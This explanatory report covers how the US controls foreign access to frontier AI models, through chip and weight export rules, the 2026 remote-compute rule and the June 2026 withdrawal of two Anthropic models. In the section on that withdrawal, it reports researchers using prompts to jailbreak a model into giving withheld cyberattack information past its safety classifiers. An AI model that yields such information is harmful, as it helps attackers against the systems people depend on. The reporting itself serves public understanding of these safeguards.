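# National control over access to frontier AI models

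## How a government can control who uses an AI model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A handful of companies make nearly all of them: OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States, and Moonshot AI, Alibaba and others in China. Most customers use these models over the internet and never have a copy, so a government with legal authority over the company can tell it whom to serve. In June 2026, for example, a US export order led Anthropic to withdraw two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, from all customers worldwide. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) calls the two countries that host frontier developers "producer states" and all others "dependent states".

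### One request from Paris

Suppose a bank in Paris wants to use a model to look for security holes in its payment software. An employee pastes in the code, and the bank's system sends it to the provider's servers in the United States with a key that identifies the bank's account. The provider checks the key and uses specialised chips to run the text through the model's weights, the billions or trillions of numbers that training produced. This step is called inference. The model generates the answer a fragment at a time, filters check it for dangerous content, and the provider sends it back to Paris. The bank receives only the text of the answer. Using a model this way is called API access, after the "application programming interface" that connects the two systems.

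A state can step in at six points.

| Point | What a state can do there | What the bank in Paris would notice |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Refuse licences to ship advanced chips to a country or company | Nothing today; over some years, fewer alternatives close to home |
| Rented computing power | Forbid data centres to rent chips to certain customers | Nothing, unless it runs a model of its own on rented machines |
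| Weights | Forbid the developer to hand the model file to foreigners | Nothing, since it never had the file |
| Running service | Order the provider to stop serving a model, or to stop serving foreigners | The model goes silent, possibly within hours |
| Outputs | Make the provider block certain kinds of answer | Refusals on security questions, normal service on the rest |
| Account | Make the provider check who its customers are and close some accounts | Its key stops working while a competitor in New York carries on |

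Controls on chips, rented computing power and model weights mostly determine who can build or host a model the following year, but a government order about an AI service, its outputs or its accounts can affect a customer, such as a bank, the day it is issued.

The bank in this example rents no computing power, but it might have to if it gave up the American service and ran a downloaded model that anyone may copy. *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a briefing by the law firm WilmerHale, describes remote access as using the chips in another company's data centre, typically by renting capacity, without receiving any hardware, software or technology. A US rule of November 2026 restricts such rentals, but it is aimed at companies with headquarters in China, Macau and certain other countries, not at French banks.

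A government can restrict accounts only as precisely as the provider can tell users apart. Rozenshtein (2026) argues in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the June order cut off customers worldwide, including Americans, because it covered foreign nationals and Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality. A provider that checked passports would therefore let Washington target such an order much more precisely.

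A government can also limit the capability of the models that foreign users get, instead of cutting off their access. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026) describes a possible regime of "capability tiering", in which different countries receive different versions of the same American system. The Straits Times' *AI has granted America vast new powers*, an editorial first published in The Economist, compares this to fighter aircraft, where America kept the F-22 for itself and its allies got the F-35. A bank in a country that received a weaker version would keep its account but get weaker answers, perhaps without being able to tell.

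### Copying weights and switching off a service

A model's weights are stored in a file, and anyone with that file and enough computing power can run the model. A government order cannot undo a copy that has already been made, so a government that wants to control weights has to act before they leave the developer's control. Some developers deliberately publish their weights, and models released this way are called open-weight models.

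Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. Developers store weights at various precisions, but as a rough guide, at one byte each the file would be 2.8 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard disk. Loading the weights to run the model would fill the memory of twenty Nvidia H200 chips, at 140 gigabytes each, and answering questions takes additional memory. Anyone who has the file therefore still needs chips to run it, and governments can stop chip shipments at customs.

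With API access, the model file stays on the provider's servers. Those servers process each question as it arrives, so the provider can refuse any question. The Paris bank could use a model for a year and build its security checks around it, but if the service stopped, the bank would have only the answers it had saved.

### The vocabulary of export control

The US tool for most of this is export control. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The regulations cover goods, software and "technology", which here means technical information. Four of their terms come up often.

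A company needs a licence from the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which is permission for a particular export, before it can send an advanced AI chip to a firm headquartered in China. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (BIS, 2026) restates this requirement.

A foreign person is any person, including a company, that is not a US person. Under the definitions in *Deemed Exports*, a University of Pittsburgh guide for its own staff, a bank incorporated only in France is a foreign person, but a subsidiary it incorporates in New York is a US person.

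When someone in the United States releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person there, BIS treats it as a "deemed export" to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. A laboratory in California that shows controlled design files to an Indian engineer on a work visa has therefore exported them to India. If the engineer has since become a British citizen, the same act is an export to the United Kingdom. If she has become a permanent resident of the United States, the rule does not apply to her, according to BIS's *Deemed exports*.

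An is-informed letter imposes an export licence requirement on one company as soon as the company receives it, without a public rule or comment period. BIS has used these letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Rozenshtein thinks the June order probably worked the same way, though the government has not published its legal basis.

Under these definitions, a licence requirement on weights would not affect the Paris bank, because the weights behind an API never leave the provider's servers. As Rozenshtein points out, it would instead affect those of the company's own staff who are neither citizens nor permanent residents, and they may include the researchers best placed to fix whatever worried the government. BIS put some model weights on its control list in January 2025, but never enforced the control and removed it in November 2026. To restrict the bank, the law has to cover the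 service or its outputs. The regulations arguably cover some outputs already, since they define technology as information necessary for the development or use of controlled items, and working instructions for a cyberattack might qualify. Lawyers disagree about whether merely using a model from abroad is an export.

### How concentrated production is

These controls matter to France because so few countries make frontier models. According to *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, the United States and China hold 90% of the computing power needed to develop and deploy frontier AI, and their companies have developed virtually all of the top-ranked models. The page is part of the Sovereign AI Index, which the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, updated in August 2026.

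The 90% figure is older than the index. Its footnote cites an estimate for May 2025 from Epoch AI, a research group that counts AI hardware. That estimate placed about three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance in the United States and 15% in China. (GPUs are the chips that do most AI work.) The underlying dataset covered only an estimated 10–20% of the world total, and Epoch AI has since retired it, though it believed the distribution to be broadly representative. The figure is therefore a reasonable estimate from an incomplete sample, and it is well over a year out of date. It also combines two very unequal shares, which is probably more important than its exact value. On these numbers, the United States has five times as much as China. According to The Economist's leader, the American lead over Europe is perhaps fifteen to one, which would leave Europe with about 5% of the world's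 total.

Private firms own most AI supercomputers. Industry's share of AI computing power rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). A government that wants to use this concentration of computing power therefore has to order or persuade companies to cooperate.

The American lead is even larger in revenue. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reported in October 2026 that China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. But the lead can disappear when usage is measured instead. Lawfare noted that on OpenRouter, a platform that forwards requests to many different models, Chinese open-weight models went from under 2% of traffic in late 2024 to roughly 61% of usage among the top models in 2026. OpenRouter's customers have already chosen to shop around, so their behavior is a poor guide to what banks do, but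 it does show that many users can switch models when they want to.

### Hubs that can cut off or watch

In *Weaponized Interdependence*, Farrell and Newman (2019) set out the theory most often applied here. They argue that most traffic in a network eventually runs through a few hubs, because newcomers tend to connect to whoever already has the most connections and services become more useful as more people join. Those hubs are mostly in rich countries, above all the United States. A state with authority over a hub can deny others the use of it, which Farrell and Newman call the chokepoint effect. It can also collect the information that passes through, which they call the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's plan for a building in which one observer can see everybody. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, summarizes the idea as exploiting one's position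 in a network for bargaining advantage.

Besides authority over the hub, the state needs domestic institutions, meaning laws and agencies that can give orders and enforce them. Farrell and Newman's two cases differ on this point. SWIFT, a cooperative near Brussels, carries the messages that tell banks to move money, and by 2016 it served about 11,000 financial institutions. The United States and its allies could both monitor SWIFT's traffic and shut others out. On the internet, the United States could require the big companies to hand over information but had no institutions for cutting other countries off.

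The hub of a model service is clearly under American jurisdiction, but the institutions for controlling access to it are only partly built. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) reports that the White House issued an executive order explicitly barring mandatory government licensing of AI, then placed two models under export controls, which critics called licensing by another name.

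The network part of Farrell and Newman's argument fits frontier models worst. A bank uses SWIFT because other banks use it, and a bank that left alone would have nobody to send messages to. The Paris bank, by contrast, can replace Anthropic's model without consulting anyone. Farrell and Newman say in a footnote that their argument is unlikely to apply to commodities that have many suppliers and do not need network infrastructure. Frontier models have few suppliers, but mainly because of the cost of training and computing power. This looks more like ordinary dependence on a scarce import, which Farrell and Newman treat as a separate kind of power. Such a chokepoint gives a government power only to the extent that the best model it can withhold is better than the best one it cannot.

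The gap between models may be close to nothing for summarising loan files, but it can matter a great deal in security. The Economist's leader describes a hypothetical attacker with version 5 of a model and a defender limited to version 4. If version 5 finds just one more vulnerability, the defender loses. The bank's request in the example above concerns security, so small differences between models matter much more to the bank than they would to a marketing department.

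Withholding access can also hurt the country that controls the models. Anthropic says that 80% of its consumer use is overseas, and every cut-off gives foreign customers a reason to try a Chinese model. The United States depends on other countries too, since its AI industry relies on Dutch lithography machines (which print circuits onto chips) and Taiwanese factories.

Government surveillance through AI providers has received less attention than control over access. When a bank sends its code to a model, the provider receives it in a form the model can read. A government that could compel the provider to keep and hand over such requests would therefore learn a good deal about the bank's weak points. This is an inference from how the service works, as Farrell and Newman's evidence comes from financial messages and internet traffic.

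### What "AI sovereignty" can mean

Two days after the June order, Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney blamed such situations on overreliance on certain models, Axios reported. Many governments already held that view and were spending money on what they called sovereign AI. The CNAS index lists 185 government-backed projects, and *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (CNAS, 2026) counts 67 countries behind them. The term "sovereign AI" covers at least four aims, and a country can achieve one while being unable to achieve the others.

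The most ambitious approach is to train models as good as the leaders' and keep doing so. Woodward and Rogoyski think only a handful of states can do this, because the cost of staying at the leading edge rises by a factor of two to three and a half each year. About 40% of the model projects in the CNAS index do train from scratch, but two-thirds of those models have fewer than 70 billion weights, less than a fortieth as many as Kimi K3. Even a state that succeeded would still depend on foreign hardware. For example, a consortium led by SK Telecom trained South Korea's A.X K1, which has 519 billion weights, on as many as 1,536 chips from the American company Nvidia.

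Running models domestically is a more modest aim. According to CNAS, most countries' goal at the model layer is to be able to run, modify and govern a model without relying on a foreign company's API or licence terms. They usually do this by adapting a foreign open-weight model. Of the 25 projects that disclose their starting point, 14 use Llama, from the American company Meta. This dependence is limited, because nobody can switch off a copy that already sits in a ministry's data centre, but the ministry can still lose access to the next version and the next shipment of chips. Nvidia supplies 45% of the infrastructure projects in the index, which is why CNAS argues that national data centres shift a country's exposure to another layer of American technology rather than removing it.

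A third aim is control over data and law, so that a bank's records stay in the country and the country's own courts and regulators decide what happens to them. This partly addresses the worry about foreign surveillance, but does little to protect the bank from losing access to the model. An American provider could serve the Paris bank from a data centre outside Paris, under French privacy law, and the US government could still order it to stop. In Switzerland, the canton of Ticino keeps both the data and the model under domestic control. It adapted Apertus, a Swiss model trained from scratch, to translate confidential documents. Apertus is well below the frontier, but the adapted version does this one task better than Meta's Llama Scout.

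The last is an assured right of use, under which the model stays in California and the dependent state gets a binding promise of continued access, or at least of notice before access ends. Woodward and Rogoyski put negotiated guarantees of this kind first in their list of remedies. Customers in allied countries had no such guarantee in June, when they lost access without warning or contractual remedy. A right of use requires a producer state willing to bind itself, but no chips or training run. The CNAS index, which sorts projects into infrastructure, models and data, has no category for it.

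## Two published rules: model weights in 2025, rented computing power in 2026

BIS has published two rules on who outside the United States may have the means to build or run frontier AI. In January 2025 it required licences to export the weights of the largest closed models, and to export advanced chips to nearly every country. In November 2026 it abolished most of that system and issued a rule covering computing power that companies rent abroad. The Paris bank could have kept using its American model under either rule. The rules matter to dependent states because they affect what those states can build or host at home.

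### The AI Diffusion Rule and classification 4E091

BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, came out on 15 January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. BIS mainly feared that model weights would be stolen. A thief could copy the weights at will and more easily remove safeguards, such as those against helping to design a weapon. BIS therefore added entry 4E091 to its control list, covering the weights of "closed" models (those whose developers keep the weights private) trained with at least 10^26 operations. Sending such weights to any country would require a licence, with exceptions for favoured countries.

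An operation is a single step of arithmetic, such as one multiplication, and 10^26 is a one followed by 26 zeros. Engineers estimate the total for a training run with a rule of thumb:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, two to process the token and four to work out how to adjust the weight. A hypothetical model with 400 billion parameters trained on 42 trillion tokens would therefore take about 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4.2 × 10^13) = 1.008 × 10^26 operations, just over the threshold of 10^26. A model with twice as many parameters would reach the threshold with half as many tokens. BIS also counted later training, so fine-tuning could push a model over the threshold.

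BIS used the number of training operations as a stand-in for danger because a model's performance tends to rise with the computing power used to train it, and because developers set a budget of operations before training starts. It admitted that better measures might emerge. One good reason to want one is that two models trained with the same number of operations can differ a lot in what they can do. BIS noted that closed developers get more capability than open ones from the same computing power because they have better algorithms.

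BIS exempted open-weight models and, within limits, versions of them that had been trained further. It also exempted closed models weaker than the best open-weight model, since nobody would bother to steal a model when they could download a better one. That exemption was not limited to American models. If BIS had been applying 4E091 when Moonshot AI published Kimi K3 in July 2026, the release might have exempted some American weights from control.

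BIS also waived the deemed-export requirement for employees of companies headquartered in the United States or a favoured country, so laboratories could have kept their foreign researchers working on controlled weights. It claimed jurisdiction over closed models trained abroad on chips made with US technology. A country that paid for a frontier model and trained it at home on Nvidia hardware could therefore still have needed American permission to send the weights elsewhere.

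### Eighteen favoured countries and a cap for most others

The Diffusion Rule sorted the world into three tiers. The top tier included the United States and 18 other places: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. The bottom tier included Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo (BIS's Country Group D:5), such as China, Russia and Iran. The middle tier included everywhere else, including 17 of the 27 members of the European Union.

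| Customer's location and headquarters | Advanced chips | Closed weights above the threshold | Use through an API |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States and the 18 | Generally no licence, after certifying compliance | No licence, if the holder met security conditions | No new restriction |
| Middle tier | Licences up to a national cap, small orders exempt | BIS would normally refuse | No new restriction |
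| Arms-embargoed countries and Macau | BIS would normally refuse | BIS would normally refuse | No new restriction |

The caps used a unit called total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800 (15,832 before rounding). It runs twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is the same.

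A middle-tier country could import a total of 790 million TPP from 2025 through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. Its government could double that limit by promising to protect the chips. An individual customer could also buy up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. Each company that passed a security review could install the equivalent of up to about 320,000 H100s in each country by 2027. BIS said it had set that ceiling about a year behind the clusters it expected the most advanced models to need.

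American cloud companies that wanted a general authorisation to build abroad also had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States and put no more than 7% in any one country outside the favoured group.

### Why the weights rule left API customers alone

Poland was in the Diffusion Rule's middle tier, so a Polish company could hardly have obtained the weights of a model above the threshold, and Polish data centres would have competed for chips under the national cap. But a bank in Warsaw could still have used such a model through an API, just as the Paris bank did, because 4E091 controlled the weights, which never leave the provider when a customer uses the API.

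BIS intended this, writing that by focusing on where weights and large chip clusters are physically located, it could keep even the most advanced models available worldwide through apps and APIs. The 2025 rule therefore treated API access as the safe way to share frontier AI with the world, but the export order of June 2026 cut off that access.

The regulations included a sort of assurance in one condition for approved foreign data centres. As CustomsMobile reproduces it, offering API access or renting out chips for inference was not prohibited, and would be only if Washington placed equivalent restrictions on computers in the United States. The condition applied to one licensing programme, and foreign customers could not have enforced it. BIS abolished the programme in November 2026, which presumably ended the assurance too.

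The 2025 rule was stricter about training on rented machines. Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) describes a new "red flag", a warning sign that a company has to investigate, for cloud firms helping a foreign customer train a model above the threshold. The risk is that the customer might take the finished weights back to its own country.

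### A rule that BIS never enforced

Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the Diffusion Rule. On 13 May, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule, according to Mondaq's *Post-Recission*, but BIS only promised that month not to enforce it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) links the decision to protests from industry and from American partners and allies.

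The text stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months. CustomsMobile's copy, which it last checked for updates on 26 August 2026, still mentions 4E091. BIS formally removed most of the Diffusion Rule, including 4E091, on 19 November 2026. BIS had issued the rule in early 2025, which some commentary wrongly gives as the date of the rescission. During the June 2026 episode, US regulations therefore still contained a control on frontier weights that the government had said it would not apply.

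The long interval also caused trouble for chip exporters. Since November 2023 they had needed a licence to supply advanced chips to any company with a Chinese parent, even one operating outside China. The Diffusion Rule had moved that requirement, for the most powerful chips, to a different part of the regulations, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* explains. After BIS announced that it would ignore the Diffusion Rule, companies were unsure whether the older requirement still applied. It was not until 31 May 2026 that BIS told them it did, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

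### Renting the chips one cannot buy

A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore could not buy H100s without a licence, but nearly everyone believed it could rent them from a Singaporean company. A commentary in National Law Review (2026) says that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then rose into the top ten importers of advanced American AI chips, far above what their economies would suggest, as data centres there served customers in China.

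Mondaq relates that a Chinese company reportedly sent engineers to Malaysia with 80 terabytes of training data to develop models in data centres full of American chips and bring the results back. If this is accurate, the company got the models it would have wanted the chips for without bringing any chips into China.

Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company with data centres in Malaysia, turned the practice into a major political controversy. It bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips in two years, according to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026), and denies diverting any to China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November 2026 after press reports tied him to a former Megaspeed executive. BIS released its new rule four days later and stated in the press release (BIS, 2026) that the Treasury Department and the National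 Security Council had directed and written the rule.

### Who needs a licence under section 744.24

The core of the November rule is a new section, 744.24, of the Export Administration Regulations. Suppose a server maker wants to ship 1,000 H100s to a data centre in Norway and knows that the operator will rent 800 of them to a company headquartered in Shenzhen. The server maker now needs a BIS licence for the shipment. Section 744.24 applies worldwide, so it would also need one if the data centre were in any other foreign country.

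The requirement starts when a data centre gives restricted companies access to more than 12 million TPP. Each H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so 758 of them exceed the threshold. Fewer of Nvidia's newer B200 chips are needed, 334 according to National Law Review's commentary, or five of the large racks that hold 72 each.

The threshold is far too low to single out frontier training. Training the illustrative model from the Diffusion Rule on 758 H100s would take more than four years at the chips' peak speed, and more than ten if they averaged 40% of it. A Chinese company can still rent enough computing power abroad to run a respectable AI service without triggering section 744.24, but not a very large one. For example, 757 H200s, which have the same TPP as H100s, could hold about 37 copies of a model the size of Kimi K3, at twenty chips each. The limit is also less than half of what the Diffusion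 Rule would have let a single middle-tier customer buy in one year without a licence.

An operator cannot avoid the threshold by spreading the chips over several buildings, because BIS counts the chips in "linked data centers" together. Morrison Foerster describes these as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. If the Norwegian operator rented 700 H100s in Norway to the Shenzhen company and 100 at a linked site in Sweden to another Chinese customer, the total would be 800 and the licence requirement would apply.

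Restricted companies are those with headquarters, or an ultimate parent with headquarters, in Macau or one of the 22 arms-embargoed countries. This includes a Singaporean subsidiary of a Beijing firm, but not a German firm merely because it employs a Chinese engineer. The status of a start-up with its head office in Singapore and a large Chinese shareholder is less clear. BIS expects data centres to check whether restricted persons directly or indirectly own or control a customer, and Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) includes companies owned or controlled in this way in the restricted group itself. Most other summaries mention only headquarters and ultimate parent, so a cautious data-centre operator will probably turn the start-up away given the uncertainty.

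BIS made sellers do much of the enforcement work. To show that it did not know of a restricted use, a chip seller should find out how the data centre checks its own customers. "Knowledge" in export law includes being aware that something is highly probable. If the data centre refuses to answer, or cannot, BIS will presume that the seller knew, unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping. The seller must therefore find out about customers it has no contract with, and the data centre must tell a supplier who its tenants are.

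The rule also covers chips that have already arrived. According to a separate summary in National Law Review (2026), if a data centre later starts renting controlled chips to restricted companies above the threshold, its owner or operator must get authorisation. Data centres that were already doing so before publication have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. If they continue without one, they "face future export restrictions". The whole rule has been in force since 19 November, although some early press reports took the 90 days to be a delay before it took effect.

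One exemption lets restricted companies rent unlimited computing power for commercial recommender systems, the software that picks products or videos for users of a shop or social network, provided someone files the required notice. Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power* says the system must do nothing else and may not contain a model capable of generating new content. As online shops and social networks build generative models into their products, fewer of them will qualify.

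### Added licences for five countries

The November rule also requires a licence for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever will use them, because BIS sees an unacceptable risk that the chips will end up in restricted countries. BIS will decide case by case and consider how well each country enforces export controls and cooperates with American investigators. The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list.

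Companies headquartered in the United States, and their subsidiaries, are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports listing the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, the product, the quantity and the date. A Malaysian telecoms company that wants 200 chips for its own data centre must therefore get a licence, while Amazon can install 20,000 nearby without one if the exporter files the reports. The reports will also show the US government in fair detail who holds advanced computing power in the region, a version of what Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect.

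### Does the November rule cover the use of a finished model?

The 2026 rule mainly covers computing power. It requires a licence to export or transfer chips and servers above a threshold that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sets in total processing performance (TPP). Attaching the licence to hardware also lets BIS partly avoid the dispute over whether it has legal power over remote services, because it can threaten to withhold the next delivery of chips.

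One clause goes further and, according to Jones Day, requires a licence when remote access is used to train or supply models that then go to restricted companies. Asianet Newsable paraphrases it as covering intermediaries that train models for restricted companies, take part in training them or supply them. The part about training closes a loophole. Without a licence, a Malaysian firm cannot train a model to order on 1,000 H100s and hand the weights to a customer in Beijing who has never logged in to the chips.

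On Jones Day's reading, the word "supply" means section 744.24 can cover the use of a finished model. Suppose a Thai company runs an open-weight model on 1,000 H100s and sells all the answers to an app maker in China. The app maker gets no chips or weights, but this still looks like supplying a model to a restricted company, and with that many chips the Thai company would need a licence. The section covers such use only when the customer is a restricted company, the threshold is exceeded, and the data centre is outside the United States.

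Thousands of customers share the same chips in an ordinary API, so it is unclear how much TPP any one of them has "access" to. A provider could count the whole cluster or only the share that Chinese customers use at a given moment, and the totals would be very different. Morrison Foerster calls the threshold and the method for adding facilities together key issues for public comments, which BIS is accepting until 19 January 2027.

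The rule does not cover computing power rented from inside the United States, whoever the customer is. According to National Law Review's commentary, this is because chips installed there have not been exported.

### The case for the rule and the complaints against it

BIS argues that a ban on buying makes little sense without a ban on renting. It called the new requirement a logical extension of the existing one, according to Mediafax's *SUA iau măsuri pentru a bloca accesul de la distanță al Chinei*, which cites Al Jazeera. The narrow point about renting is hard to dispute, because a model trained on rented chips is as good as one trained on owned chips. The Malaysian case suggests that Chinese developers treated renting as a substitute for buying. *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions*, from the Singaporean broadcaster CNA, quotes Matthias Hendrichs, an adviser to AI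 companies, as saying that most reported cases of chips or computing power reaching Chinese firms in the past two years ran through South-East Asia.

The rule's weak spot is its inconsistency with other US policy. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed the licensing policy for some chips in January, and Washington has allowed limited shipments of H200s to China. A Chinese company may therefore own H200s in Shanghai with a licence, but a data centre operator in Oslo may need a licence before renting it large numbers of the same chips. Analysts quoted in The Straits Times' *New US AI and data centre curbs threaten South-east Asia’s tech ambitions* said Chinese companies can also keep leasing data centres in the United States. Allowing licensed sales and US leasing can be defended, since Washington can use licences to track who has the chips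 and can inspect or shut down a data centre in Virginia more easily than one in Johor. But the purpose is then to keep Chinese computing where the United States can see and limit it, rather than to deny it altogether. The same analysts thought the government had rushed the rule out, and they pointed to drafting errors.

Nvidia lobbied against restrictions on remote access before BIS issued them, arguing that they would backfire on the United States. Nvidia has an interest because it sells the chips, but its argument has some force, since Chinese firms that cannot rent Nvidia hardware have more reason to buy Chinese hardware. In the short run, Chinese firms were rushing to lock in capacity abroad before a rule arrived, according to a 12 November Reuters report cited by The Tech Portal. The 90-day deadline for existing services addresses this.

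Lawyers have focused on whether renting computing power to Chinese companies has been restricted since 2023, as BIS now maintains. The 2023 rule covered chips sent abroad "for an entity" headquartered in China, and BIS reads this as covering a chip in Malaysia that mainly serves a Chinese tenant. It applies a 50% test to decide who the main user is. Morrison Foerster calls the agency's assertions about earlier deployments "contestable". Both The Straits Times and CNA's *Why is the US targeting Southeast Asia* report that such rentals were not illegal before 16 November 2026. BIS has not helped its case by announcing a new rule to deal with the problem. If its reading stands, data centres that took legal advice and believed they were compliant could face penalties for contracts they signed years ago.

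Singapore's government said within hours that it was studying the details and talking to American officials about how to facilitate "trusted access" for Singapore companies, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*. The newspaper expects a two-tier market, with strict licensing for local operators and exemptions for Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Singapore's home affairs ministry has also complained that American investigators did little to help its inquiries into server sales, despite repeated requests.

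Malaysia probably has the most to lose. It has approved 385.7 billion ringgit (about $95 billion) of data-centre investment since 2021, and shares in two Malaysian data-centre builders fell nearly 20% the day after the announcement. NextShark's *U.S. limits AI chip sales to four Southeast Asian countries* repeats these figures from other outlets, and one day of share prices is a poor guide to several years of investment. Delays may be more serious than the fall in share prices. The article cites an analyst who recalled that an earlier American chip rule held up project awards by six to seven months. Hendrichs also expects new projects to be delayed by months, and told CNA that lenders will wait if nobody can tell them when the chips will arrive.

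Some analysts reply that only part of the business depends on China. Lim Siew Khee of the brokerage CGS International expects ordinary corporate cloud services, sovereign AI and domestic digitalisation to sustain investment more broadly. Hendrichs says the change will affect firms that rent from an American cloud provider less. Both may be right about total investment, but Hendrichs expects a greater effect on "telcos, research institutes and sovereign AI projects" that want to own their chips. Section 1 described running an open-weight model domestically as the modest route to sovereign AI. In five countries, that route now starts with an application to BIS, which renting from an American company does not require.

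Tightening its own export controls does not seem to be enough to keep a country off the list. BIS listed Malaysia even though it has required a permit to export American AI chips since July 2025. By contrast, the United Arab Emirates had promised matching investments in American data centres, and in July 2026 the Commerce Department, which oversees BIS, approved the Emirati government and certain companies to receive advanced chips without a licence.

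## The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026

Both published rules left foreign customers free to use American models over the internet. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ended those customers' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by sending a letter to a single company, three days after the models were released.

### Release on 9 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic's own history of the episode, the two products share the same underlying model. Mythos 5 has far fewer safeguards than Fable 5. Anthropic sold Fable 5 to the general public but gave Mythos 5 only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme.

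The reason for the caution was the model's strong hacking ability. Anthropic claims that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. *‘Fix this code’* (Kahn, 2026) provides some outside support for this, reporting that Mythos was the first model to complete both of the simulated targets on which the UK's AI Security Institute tests hacking ability.

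For the public version, Anthropic added classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block the ones that look dangerous. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that when they blocked a question about cybersecurity or biology, an older model called Opus 4.8 would answer it instead. Anthropic also kept Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate attempts to get round the safeguards. A foreign bank that used Fable therefore left a month of its requests with an American company, which makes the surveillance risk from section 1 a little more concrete.

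### The letter of 12 June

On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, warned senior US officials about Fable. According to press reports collected in *A warning from Amazon* (Nolan, 2026), Amazon researchers had used a series of prompts to get information about cyberattacks that the model should have withheld. A prompt that gets past a model's safeguards is called a jailbreak. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and also supplies it with computing power, so it had no obvious interest in hurting the company. Officials then held several calls with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

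The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Eastern Time on Friday, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the company must get a licence before exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report in News Times based on a copy of the letter. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the document as an is-informed letter, which meant it took effect at once. Whether export law gave Lutnick this power is disputed.

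Simon Willison, a software developer, recorded the shutdown with a script that sent Fable a greeting about once a minute. He published the log in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (Willison, 2026). Fable answered just before 9:58 pm Eastern. The next attempt, at 9:59 pm, 4 hours and 38 minutes after the letter arrived, returned an error message with an instruction to use Opus 4.8.

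A source familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that the company had 90 minutes to pull the model, which is hard to reconcile with the log. If the 90 minutes began with the letter, they ended at 6:51 pm, about three hours before Willison lost access. The deadline may have come in an earlier phone call, or Anthropic may have missed it. Either way, customers had at most an evening's warning, and only if they read the news.

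### From foreign nationals to every customer

American citizens in the United States could lawfully have kept using Fable 5 after 5:21 pm. Anthropic cut off their access anyway because, it says, it could not reliably verify users' nationality in real time.

Some developers at Legion, a US company that builds software for lawyers, are Canadians working from Canada, according to *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026), a Bloomberg report published in The Star. Under Lutnick's letter, Anthropic could serve Legion's American engineers but needed a licence to serve the Canadians. Anthropic could not have told from Legion's account key which of them had typed a question. The same problem arises with the many companies that build products on a model and pass on questions from their own users, with whom Anthropic has no direct contact.

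Blocking internet addresses outside the United States would have been much quicker than checking passports, but it would not have been enough because Lutnick's letter also covered foreign persons inside the country, such as a French student in Boston. If he had restricted only foreign destinations, Anthropic might have kept the service running for most Americans. Anthropic also had reason not to guess users' nationalities, since serving one foreigner by mistake could have been a crime, while wrongly cutting off an American would lose it only revenue and goodwill.

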